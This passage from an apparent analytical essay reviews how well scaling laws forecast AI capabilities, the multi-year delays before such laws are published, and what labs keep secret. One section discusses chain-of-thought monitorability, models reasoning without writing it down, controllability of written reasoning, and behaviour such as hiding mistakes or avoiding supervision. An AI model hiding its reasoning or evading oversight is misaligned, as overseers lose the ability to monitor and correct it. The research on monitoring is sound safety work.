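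The link between loss and ability is much firmer when the method stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss had similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks, even when the architecture was randomized, as long as the mix of training data did not change. A new architecture trained on the same text might keep the same link. A paradigm with different data or an extra training stage, like most of the candidates in the previous sections, probably would not.

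Even within one paradigm, researchers have mostly learned which abilities go with which loss only after those abilities appeared. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The second figure is a forecast, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to help someone worried about cyberattacks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

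Mowshowitz points out that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came out almost three years apart and reasoning models arrived in between. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

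### Forecasting in two stages

The usual way to forecast a test score has two stages. A scaling law first predicts the loss from the compute, and a second curve then converts the loss into accuracy on a particular test. The second curve is often a logistic function:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L - L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the accuracy of random guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above that accuracy. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets how abruptly accuracy changes around L₀.

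Errors in the two stages can add up. In an invented example, a test has four answer choices, so b is 0.25 and a is 0.75, while k is 10 and L₀ is 2.00. A model with a loss of 2.00 will score 62.5%. If the first stage predicts a loss of 2.05, an error of only 2.5%, the forecast falls to 53.3%. If the second stage also underestimates L₀ as 1.95, it falls to 45.2%.

As with the sigmoids for reinforcement learning, small runs may not reveal the second error. A model with a loss of 2.50 would score 25.5% if L₀ were 2.00 and 25.3% if it were 1.95, a difference too small to measure on a test of 1,000 questions.

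### Forecasting the score directly

Researchers at Apple tried leaving out the intermediate loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained transformers with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments. (Jakub Krajewski also led the study of fine-grained mixture-of-experts models.) They tested the models on 12 common benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and short programming problems, and fitted

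-log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve.

The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across the 12 benchmarks, with errors from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage procedure. That comparison probably leaves out some of the harder benchmarks, because the direct formula's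 relative error over all 12 was 4.7%.

A closer fit to the smaller runs did not always produce a more accurate forecast. On one set of science questions, the two-stage logistic curve fit those runs more closely than a broken power law did but extrapolated less accurately.

Direct fitting is attractive for a new paradigm because it does not assume that the old link between loss and ability still holds. But the small runs must already be able to do the task. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, and they found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When they trained models on general web text alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They did not test mixture-of-experts models or the effect of later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

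One advantage of the two-stage procedure is that a forecaster can reuse the second curve if the link between loss and ability still holds in the new paradigm. The forecaster then has to fit only the first curve, using runs that need little compute. But checking whether the link still holds requires testing fairly capable models of the new kind.

### Letting a network learn the curves

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast scores with a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 language-model training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample of text, and forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%.

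Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy. The logistic curves had an advantage because the team gave them the true future loss, so their error comes only from the conversion and includes none from forecasting the loss.

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | Smaller models | Other runs, plus the first 20% of the run being forecast |
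| Forecasts | Larger models | The rest of the same run |
| Increase in compute | Up to 6.7 times | Up to 5 times |
| Mean error | 2.0 points on 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points on 66 tasks |

The two methods have similar errors by coincidence, since they are used for different questions. Only the first makes predictions about a model before anyone has begun to train it.

About 90% of the neural predictor's improvement over the logistic curves came from using a network that took the earlier scores as input. The other 10% came from the probabilities for individual words. Average loss added nothing, which makes sense because two models can have the same average loss but make their mistakes in different places.

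Hu and colleagues also tried the methods on two model families unlike those in the training data. One of the models mixed a transformer's attention with recurrent layers. The logistic curves and broken power laws had errors about four times as large on these families as on familiar ones, while the neural predictor remained the most accurate method. These families differed in training text and size as well as architecture, so the result does not isolate the effect of a new design. Forecasting a new paradigm would also be harder than this test, because all the models were language models and the predictor was given a fifth of each run. For a brain-like learner, for example, there would be no collection of 144 earlier runs to train a predictor on.

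### Tasks that do not improve regularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found much less regularity in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

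Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. On one test of reading and conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Scores on a test of common-sense questions scaled cleanly in one study but changed direction in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on a third test appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

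The 39% figure depends on how Lourie, Hu and Cho defined predictability, so it isn't a failure rate for forecasting in general. They counted a task as predictable if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation. A task with an S-shaped curve could therefore fail their test and still suit Krajewski and colleagues' formula. Krajewski's team at Apple also chose popular benchmarks, used one training recipe throughout, and dropped runs that scored near chance. Many tasks probably are predictable under those conditions. But a forecaster worried about a particular danger has to predict that danger, even if its curve is less smooth than others.

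### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its appendix lists 137 examples.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps appear only because of the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can jump while the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently, raising the chance per digit from 50% to 80% and then to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 33% and then to 77%.

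Critics replied that some jumps remain whatever the metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance in modular arithmetic, French-English translation and two other tasks still rose sharply when answers received partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that, under both smooth and abrupt metrics, some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

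If Du and colleagues are right, anyone who knew the loss threshold for a new ability could use a loss forecast to predict when the ability would appear. But researchers find the threshold by testing models on both sides of it, and the thresholds they know are from the old paradigm. Smoother metrics, which give partial credit, also only partly solve the problem. An attack on a computer system usually works or fails, so a forecaster who predicts a partial-credit score still has to know how high a score a working attack requires.

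### Why nothing can be fitted to a score of zero

A perfectly smooth law can still leave a forecaster without data. The table below uses Krajewski and colleagues' formula with invented constants, for a set of 100 hard tasks that nobody can solve by guessing:

| Compute (FLOP) | Success rate | Expected successes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| 10²⁰ | 10% | 10 |
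| 10²¹ | 23% | 23 |
| 10²² | 40% | 40 |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model would most likely solve none of the tasks. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm, so the fit would have to exclude that run. Under the Apple team's rule of 5 points above chance, the first usable run is the one at 10²⁰ FLOP. A team whose small runs all stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have the same data whether the ability appeared at 10²² FLOP or never appeared.

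Running more attempts or scoring each step separately can help, as with reasoning training and long agent tasks. For software vulnerabilities, researchers could record whether a system finds the faulty code, crashes the program, and turns the crash into a working attack. But if small systems never manage the last step, the curves for the first two are only indirect evidence about it.

### What has to be rebuilt

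A new paradigm may require new tests. Most existing tests assume that a system reads instructions and writes an answer, so a learner that acts in a simulated world might fail them simply because it cannot read the question. Even for language models, the methods above have little track record on hard problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried earlier approaches on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. None of the benchmarks in the Apple study measures the ability to find vulnerabilities or do research unaided.

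Researchers also have to learn elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a new system. It can involve prompts, tools, extra training or a program built around the model. The Schema system did this for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only after people had spent several years learning to work with language models. The first tests of a new paradigm would probably underestimate it. If larger systems gained more from good elicitation than smaller ones, the slope of the curve would also be too low.

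Finally, forecasters need enough systems with both a score and a measured capability. The logistic curve has four constants, so fitting it requires at least four models, and fitting it well requires considerably more. Elo ratings would need the same kind of calibration, because a given rating doesn't correspond to a fixed level of performance on a task.

Even a moderate design change can leave very few such systems. A looped language model passes its input through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out to study the effect of more loops, but identifies only one open model family, Ouro, that allows the number of loops to vary and can also reason well.

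### What a system can do and what it will do

The forecasts so far concern capability, or what a system can do when someone draws out its best performance. Danger also depends on behavior, such as whether the system follows instructions, hides mistakes or tries to avoid supervision. Even if a system has not yet misbehaved, its score can't show that it is harmless. Behavior may also depend heavily on training choices that the horizontal axis doesn't measure.

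One example is whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how this varies with pretraining, architecture and later training. They used two indirect measures. The first was how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. The second was controllability, how well the model can control what its written reasoning looks like.

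Models with lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. The team calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they get more intelligent.

The first measure is a capability, which may be why it follows the loss so closely. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for this relationship and argues that looped designs can raise the capability further. If so, a forecaster who used loss alone would underestimate how much a looped model could work out without showing its reasoning.

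Controllability is much harder to forecast from scale. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that it rose with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining, which seemed good for monitoring. By November, the company's researchers had found that reinforcement learning could increase controllability. Both results can be true, since they may involve different models and training recipes, but anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected further training to keep making models easier to monitor.

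Developers can also change the trend deliberately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models' written reasoning more informative, including in models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful to a monitor. A forecast of behavior therefore has to specify the planned training as well as the scale, and developers may not have chosen that training yet for a new paradigm. Experts who follow such trends can also misjudge their pace. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, many of the properties it tracked were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

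## The delay before scaling laws are published

Even a forecaster who could infer danger from a score would first need a scaling curve. The optimistic argument assumes that somebody measures one early, and optimists sometimes add that researchers quickly re-establish scaling laws after a paradigm change. Eight past cases provide a rough test of that claim.

In the table below, the first working system is the one later researchers built on, and a law is a published formula fitted to runs at several scales. The last two columns include only laws whose forecasts somebody has compared with a larger run. For diffusion models, the first working system comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The first law appears in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023), and the first tested law appears in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024).

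| Paradigm | First working system | First published law | Months | First law tested on a larger run | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | Transformer, June 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 31 | OpenAI (GPT-4), March 2023 | 69 |
| Vision transformers | ViT, October 2020 | Zhai and colleagues, June 2021 | 8 | *Getting ViT in Shape*, May 2023 | 31 |
| Diffusion models | June 2020 | May 2023 | 35 | Liang and colleagues, October 2024 | 52 |
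| Mixture of experts | Sparsely gated layer, January 2017 | Clark and colleagues, February 2022 | 61 | Tian and colleagues, July 2025 | 102 |
| AlphaZero-style self-play | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Jones, April 2021 | 42 | Larger boards only | – |
| Single-agent reinforcement learning | Deep Q-network, December 2013 | Hilton and colleagues, January 2023 | 109 | Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | 154 |
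| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 | Same paper | 13 |
| Spiking language models | SpikeGPT, February 2023 | Saunders and colleagues, October 2026 | 44 | Same paper | 44 |

The median delay before a first law is a little over three years. For a tested law it is about five years, or four if Jones's forecasts for larger Hex boards count as a test.

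These tests vary a lot in difficulty. Liang and colleagues fitted runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained a model with 250 times as much compute. Its loss closely matched the forecast. The held-out model in *Getting ViT in Shape* was only 1.2 times as wide as the widest model in the fit, or 1.7 times as deep as the deepest. The reasoning-model test only continued two training runs to between two and three times the compute.

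### What counts as a debut, and what counts as a law

Diffusion models show how much the answer depends on definitions:

| Published | What the researchers fitted | Months since June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | A trend line for image quality, from four models | 8 |
| May 2023 | The loss of diffusion language models | 35 |
| April 2024 | A score for how well images match their descriptions | 46 |
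| October 2024 | The loss of diffusion transformers | 52 |

The earliest of these, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), describes its results as preliminary. Image quality followed a power law fairly well, but likelihood (the probability the model assigns to real images) did not. The April 2024 entry is *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*. Six months later, Liang and colleagues still described their work as the first explicit scaling law for diffusion transformers. That claim covers only one architecture, which suggests counting the delay from December 2022, when *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* introduced it. That paper plotted image quality against compute without fitting a law. By this count, the delay was 22 months.

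The delay for mixture of experts also depends on the starting date. The 2017 system placed its experts between the layers of an LSTM, and Google published a large transformer version in June 2020. Counting from the transformer version instead of the 2017 system shortens the delay from 61 months to 20.

Researchers disagree about which scaling law came first. Jones described the Hex study as the first work on scaling laws in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Eighteen months later, Neumann and Gros knew of that study but called their own the first investigation of power-law scaling for this kind of algorithm. Jones had plotted Elo ratings and not described the resulting straight line as a power law. Neumann and Gros suggest that other scaling laws went unnoticed for the same reason.

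The date of the first tested scaling law for language models is also debatable. OpenAI reported its GPT-4 forecast in March 2023, but not in a form that outsiders could use. Zheng and colleagues instead credit DeepSeek, which published a law and checked it on larger models in January 2024. That was 79 months after the transformer appeared.

### Corrections take about two more years

The first scaling law published for a paradigm may be wrong in important ways. Hoffmann and colleagues revised Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute in March 2022, 26 months after it was published. Krajewski and colleagues overturned a main conclusion of the first mixture-of-experts law after 24 months. If the delay is measured to the correction instead of the first law, it grows from 31 months to 57 for language models and from 61 to 85 for mixture of experts.

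Finding out why a law was wrong can take longer still. The two studies that traced the error in the 2020 rule appeared in June 2024, more than four years after the rule itself. Neumann and Gros took 26 months after their first AlphaZero law to explain why larger networks sometimes played worse. Missing data probably slows this work. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the underlying scores or model checkpoints.

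Researchers are already revising some of the newer laws. Liang and colleagues' formula lets the loss fall to zero as compute grows. Eight months later, *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) questioned such formulas, because even a perfect diffusion model has a loss above zero. It estimated this minimum loss separately and added it to the curve. Researchers were still proposing new mixture-of-experts laws in September 2025, when *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* left tests on larger models to future work.

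The scaling laws for reasoning models and spiking language models are too recent to have been through much correction. If corrections again take about two years, major errors in these laws might not be found until late 2027 and late 2028, respectively.

### Why the delays are so long

The amount of compute a scaling study needs explains surprisingly little of the variation in the delay. These studies do require many training runs. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, and Hoffmann and colleagues more than 400. But Jones needed only about 500 GPU-hours of training on rented gaming processors, and the Hex law still came three and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. Khatri and colleagues used 800 times as many GPU-hours, on much faster processors, and published 13 months after o1.

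Researchers' interest in a paradigm explains more of the delay. Vision transformers had just set records on image benchmarks when Zhai and colleagues studied them, and all four of them had helped create the original ViT. Spiking language models had no comparable following, and their first scaling law came from an independent researcher and two people at a small school. Li and colleagues found that most scaling papers study transformers, and suggest this is partly because transformers have reached larger sizes than other architectures.

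The delay makes early warning harder. Safety forecasts are most useful before a paradigm starts to look impressive, but researchers mostly measure its scaling after that.

Some paradigms also lacked a good performance metric. Diffusion models do not directly maximize the likelihood of their training data, so it was unclear which metric to plot. Liang and colleagues compared two kinds of loss and two estimates of likelihood, found that all four gave similar trends, and chose training loss because it required no extra work. In single-agent reinforcement learning, the problem lasted much longer. Jones had shown in a neighboring field in April 2021 that Elo ratings scale smoothly, but it took another five and a half years for Zheng and colleagues to use them successfully to forecast performance in single-player games.

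Unstable or poorly tuned training is another cause of the delay. Khatri and colleagues wrote that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models was still more art than science, and several recipes they tried broke down in longer runs. Zhai and colleagues had to reduce memory use and change the training recipe before they could train their largest model. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that video models are more sensitive to learning rate and batch size than language models, so settings borrowed from language models could distort the scaling curve.

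Finally, finished work can wait a long time for publication. In April 2021, Jones cited Hilton and colleagues' study as forthcoming, and it came out 21 months later. Some laboratories never publish their curves, so the table probably overstates how long the best-informed developers waited.

### Which causes could shrink

Better methods have already reduced the number of training runs that scaling studies need. Zhai and colleagues used a learning-rate schedule that let them get results for several training lengths from one long run, whereas the usual schedule would have required a new run for each length. *Getting ViT in Shape* needed 115 experiments to work out how three dimensions of a network should grow, while Hoffmann and colleagues used 400 or more for model size alone.

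Other methods let engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. These methods may need adapting to a new paradigm. One of them, μP, worked for ordinary transformers, but nobody knew whether it would work for diffusion transformers until *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to them. Solving one setting also doesn't remove the need to tune the others. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a related method for the learning rate but still had to tune the batch size at every scale. To keep this tuning manageable, the researchers left out the usual reduction in learning rate at the end of training.

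AI systems that run experiments should help most with labor. A scaling study suits an AI agent because it consists of many similar runs with automatic scores. The agent could start the runs, restart the ones that fail, search for stable settings and fit the curve. If this became routine, lack of interest would matter less, because a laboratory could measure a paradigm even if nobody found it promising enough to spend a year on.

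Even with automation, the compute for the runs would cost money, and a test on a larger run would have to wait for that run. Automation may not solve the metric problem either. An agent could try a hundred metrics in a day, but it would be more likely to find one that gives a straight line by chance. The same agents would presumably also speed up work on the paradigm itself. If the delay fell from 13 months to three while development became four times faster, the forecast would arrive at about the same stage of development as before.

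### How far each paradigm grew in the meantime

Researchers who studied the older paradigms had to wait for the method as well as the data. Kaplan and colleagues made the method widely known in January 2020. Counting from then, or from the paradigm's debut if that came later, the other seven first scaling laws took 8 to 44 months to appear, with a median of 25. Although this is fast by the standards of most sciences, it is slow compared with the growth of the systems.

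For reasoning models, Khatri and colleagues note that the compute used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, which OpenAI released seven months after o1. The longest run in their study took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had already used about the same number to train R1-Zero, though on slower processors, so the new scaling law described a scale that a lab had already reached.

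The older cases look similar. The largest transformer in the original 2017 paper had about 213 million parameters. By late 2019 Google had trained one with 11 billion, while the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study had 1.5 billion. Google also built a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters 13 months before Clark and colleagues published their law. They fitted that law to models of up to 200 billion parameters, and noted that such networks had already succeeded at large scale even though no one had a good understanding of how they scaled.

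Self-play is the most extreme case, because the first systems were also among the largest. Neumann and Gros plotted AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero against the optimal network sizes they had measured on Connect Four and Pentago. Both systems had much smaller networks than would be optimal for their compute under that trend. Go and chess may follow a different trend, so this does not prove that DeepMind chose the wrong sizes, but no scaling law existed to guide the choice.

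Vision transformers are the main exception. Zhai and colleagues' scaling law was published with a model of nearly two billion parameters, about three times the size of the largest original ViT. But a team that included many of the same researchers had already trained a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer by the time *Getting ViT in Shape* checked its formula on a held-out model.

The strongest reply is that a developer planning an expensive run has good reason to fit a law first. The Chinese company Tencent did this for its video generator. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports that the developers found no suitable existing power laws for diffusion models, so they fitted their own using seven model sizes from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. This incentive makes developers less likely to build a very large system without a curve. But outsiders get no warning unless the developer publishes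 the curve, and a curve fitted to choose a model size may not cover any dangerous capability.

### Paradigms with no law to date

The table includes only paradigms that eventually got a scaling law, which biases it towards short delays. DreamCoder, a program-synthesis system from 2020 that builds its own library, still has no established law for how its library improves with scale. The brain-like learner that Byrnes expects has no entry because nobody has built one.

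Leaving out paradigms that have no published scaling law yet can change the median delay considerably. Suppose four more paradigms have each gone at least 60 months without a law (the number four is invented). Their final delays are unknown but must be at least 60 months, so including them raises the median from 38.5 months to at least 52.

Recent paradigms create a related bias. By December 2026, a paradigm that appeared in early 2023 could have a recorded delay of at most 47 months, however long such delays usually last. The short delays for recent paradigms are therefore only weak evidence that scaling laws are being published sooner. We would also need to know how many other paradigms appeared in those years and still have no published scaling law.

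Scaling laws for a dangerous paradigm might also arrive sooner than the median, because it would probably attract money and attention well before it became dangerous, as reasoning models did. Researchers might then measure its scaling within about a year. But reasoning models had the unusual advantage of inheriting their base models, test problems and pass rates from the previous paradigm. A system that learns by acting in the world would inherit much less, and the first scaling law for single-agent reinforcement learning, the closest precedent, took nine years to appear.

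## What leading laboratories keep secret

A laboratory may have a scaling curve long before anyone publishes one. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, but outsiders learned of the forecast and its result at the same time, in March 2023, so only OpenAI could have used the forecast as an early warning.

Outsiders need different things from a forecast. A regulator needs to know roughly how much compute would produce a dangerous capability and when a developer expects to use that much. An outside researcher needs the measured data points to refit the curve and check it. A rival wants the curve's slope and the training recipe to decide what to build.

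### From open papers to unlabelled axes

Between 2020 and 2022 the main laboratories published their scaling laws in detail. Kaplan and colleagues reported OpenAI's fitted constants and gave compute in absolute units, and DeepMind did the same in the Chinchilla study.

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report plotted loss against compute, but it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, so a rival could not place its own model on either axis.

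OpenAI was more open about its forecast for HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. It charted results for only the third-easiest group. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would too.

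Even fewer numbers were published about the next paradigm. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising with reinforcement-learning compute in one chart and with thinking time in another, but neither chart had numbers on its compute axis. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* described the increase in training compute for o3 only as another order of magnitude.

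| Publication | Compute axis | Performance metric |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Absolute | Loss on web text |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Fraction of GPT-4's compute | Loss on private code; pass rate on public problems |
| o1 announcement, 2024 | Logarithmic, no numbers | Public mathematics competition |
| Khatri and colleagues, 2025 | GPU-hours | Pass rate on problems from a public dataset |
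| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | FLOP | Elo in two public games |

### What outsiders can still work out

Removing the units from a logarithmic axis hides less than one might expect. Suppose a laboratory divides every compute figure by a secret constant K. Since

log(C/K) = log C - log K

the whole curve moves sideways and keeps its slope. Outsiders can still measure how quickly performance improves with each tenfold increase in compute. But they cannot tell how many FLOP any given score requires, which is the number a regulator most needs.

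An early attempt to infer GPT-4's size from a scaling law went badly wrong. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) assumed that GPT-4 followed Kaplan and colleagues' law and that its loss on code was comparable to a loss on ordinary text. These assumptions implied about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, roughly 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. A rule for mixture-of-experts models gave a more believable 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, the first estimate implies about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 100 times outsiders' current estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. The mistake was a form of curve transfer, because the paper used an old curve to interpret a system that may not have followed it.

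Leaks about hardware can allow better estimates of training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. If the processors ran at a third of their maximum speed, the training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates for xAI's largest run, however, range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

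Epoch AI had to combine several clues to estimate the compute used to train o1 and o3. It first worked out what the compute axis on OpenAI's o3 chart included. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about 25% of the AIME problems. That would be implausible if the axis included pretraining, so it probably shows reinforcement learning alone. Figures from DeepSeek and Nvidia suggested at least 10²³ FLOP for comparable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that companies were still working up to spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, which suggested less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

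These limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI considered tenfold growth in compute every three to five months. At that rate, a thousandfold uncertainty in compute makes the date when reinforcement learning would catch up with pretraining uncertain by 9 to 15 months.

### Ord's reconstruction

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), avoided the problem of absolute compute by comparing slopes. He noticed that both o1 charts covered about a hundredfold increase, which a later version with relative labels confirmed. A chart from the launch of o3 extended the training curve to a ten-thousandfold increase, on another version of the test. These are his readings, with the last two columns calculated from them:

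| Curve | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking time | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

Ord treated the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for thinking time, which gives his main estimate of 10,000 times. The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the graph. If the o1 line ended at 63% instead of 66%, the figure of 4,300 would become 10,000.

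Ord then checked the estimate against later models. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 matched its performance using about a third of the tokens, which is close to what the two slopes imply. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens. This would fit the estimate if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but Ord had no disclosed figure for GPT-5, so the result isn't an independent check.

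Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. On Ord's figures, the same gain would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers could manage the first increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. An xAI chart suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that increasing reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times might bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which developers could no longer get gains for little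 extra compute.

### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends treating the 10,000 figure with caution, because it comes from very few points on charts without numbers. The slope can also change with the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI has since doubled its own slope, which would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

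Epoch AI also doubts that the burden on users will last, because the price of a given capability falls perhaps five- to tenfold a year. Between April and December 2025, the number of tokens needed to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath benchmark fell from 43 million to 5 million, and the cost fell about threefold.

Readers raised other objections in the comments on *How well does RL scale* (2025), a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. If so, Ord's exchange rate applies only to problems that the older model could eventually solve. Ord replied that users still have to pay for longer reasoning to get most of the benefit.

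Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information reinforcement learning extracts from each FLOP. Another reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency only moves the curve sideways, as the secret constant K does. Ord accepted this and suggested that longer answers might partly explain the shallow slope. In DeepSeek's training run, answers grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows as the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. This alone would halve the slope, though developers could reduce the effect by limiting answer length. The same reader guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, not a millionfold increase.

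Ord's essay also assumed that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 cast doubt on that assumption, but they do not test his slope for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably did have the shallower slope in o1 and o3, but the charts cannot support a precise exchange rate or a forecast for later methods.

### Estimating secret efficiency

Laboratories also conceal how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted

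log-odds of score = constant + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

A developer effect of v is equivalent to 10^(v/β) times as much compute. With β at 0.79, Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes it about 61 times as compute-efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 makes it 2.3 times as efficient. Some of this advantage may come from training on the outputs of larger models, in which case another developer supplied part of the compute.

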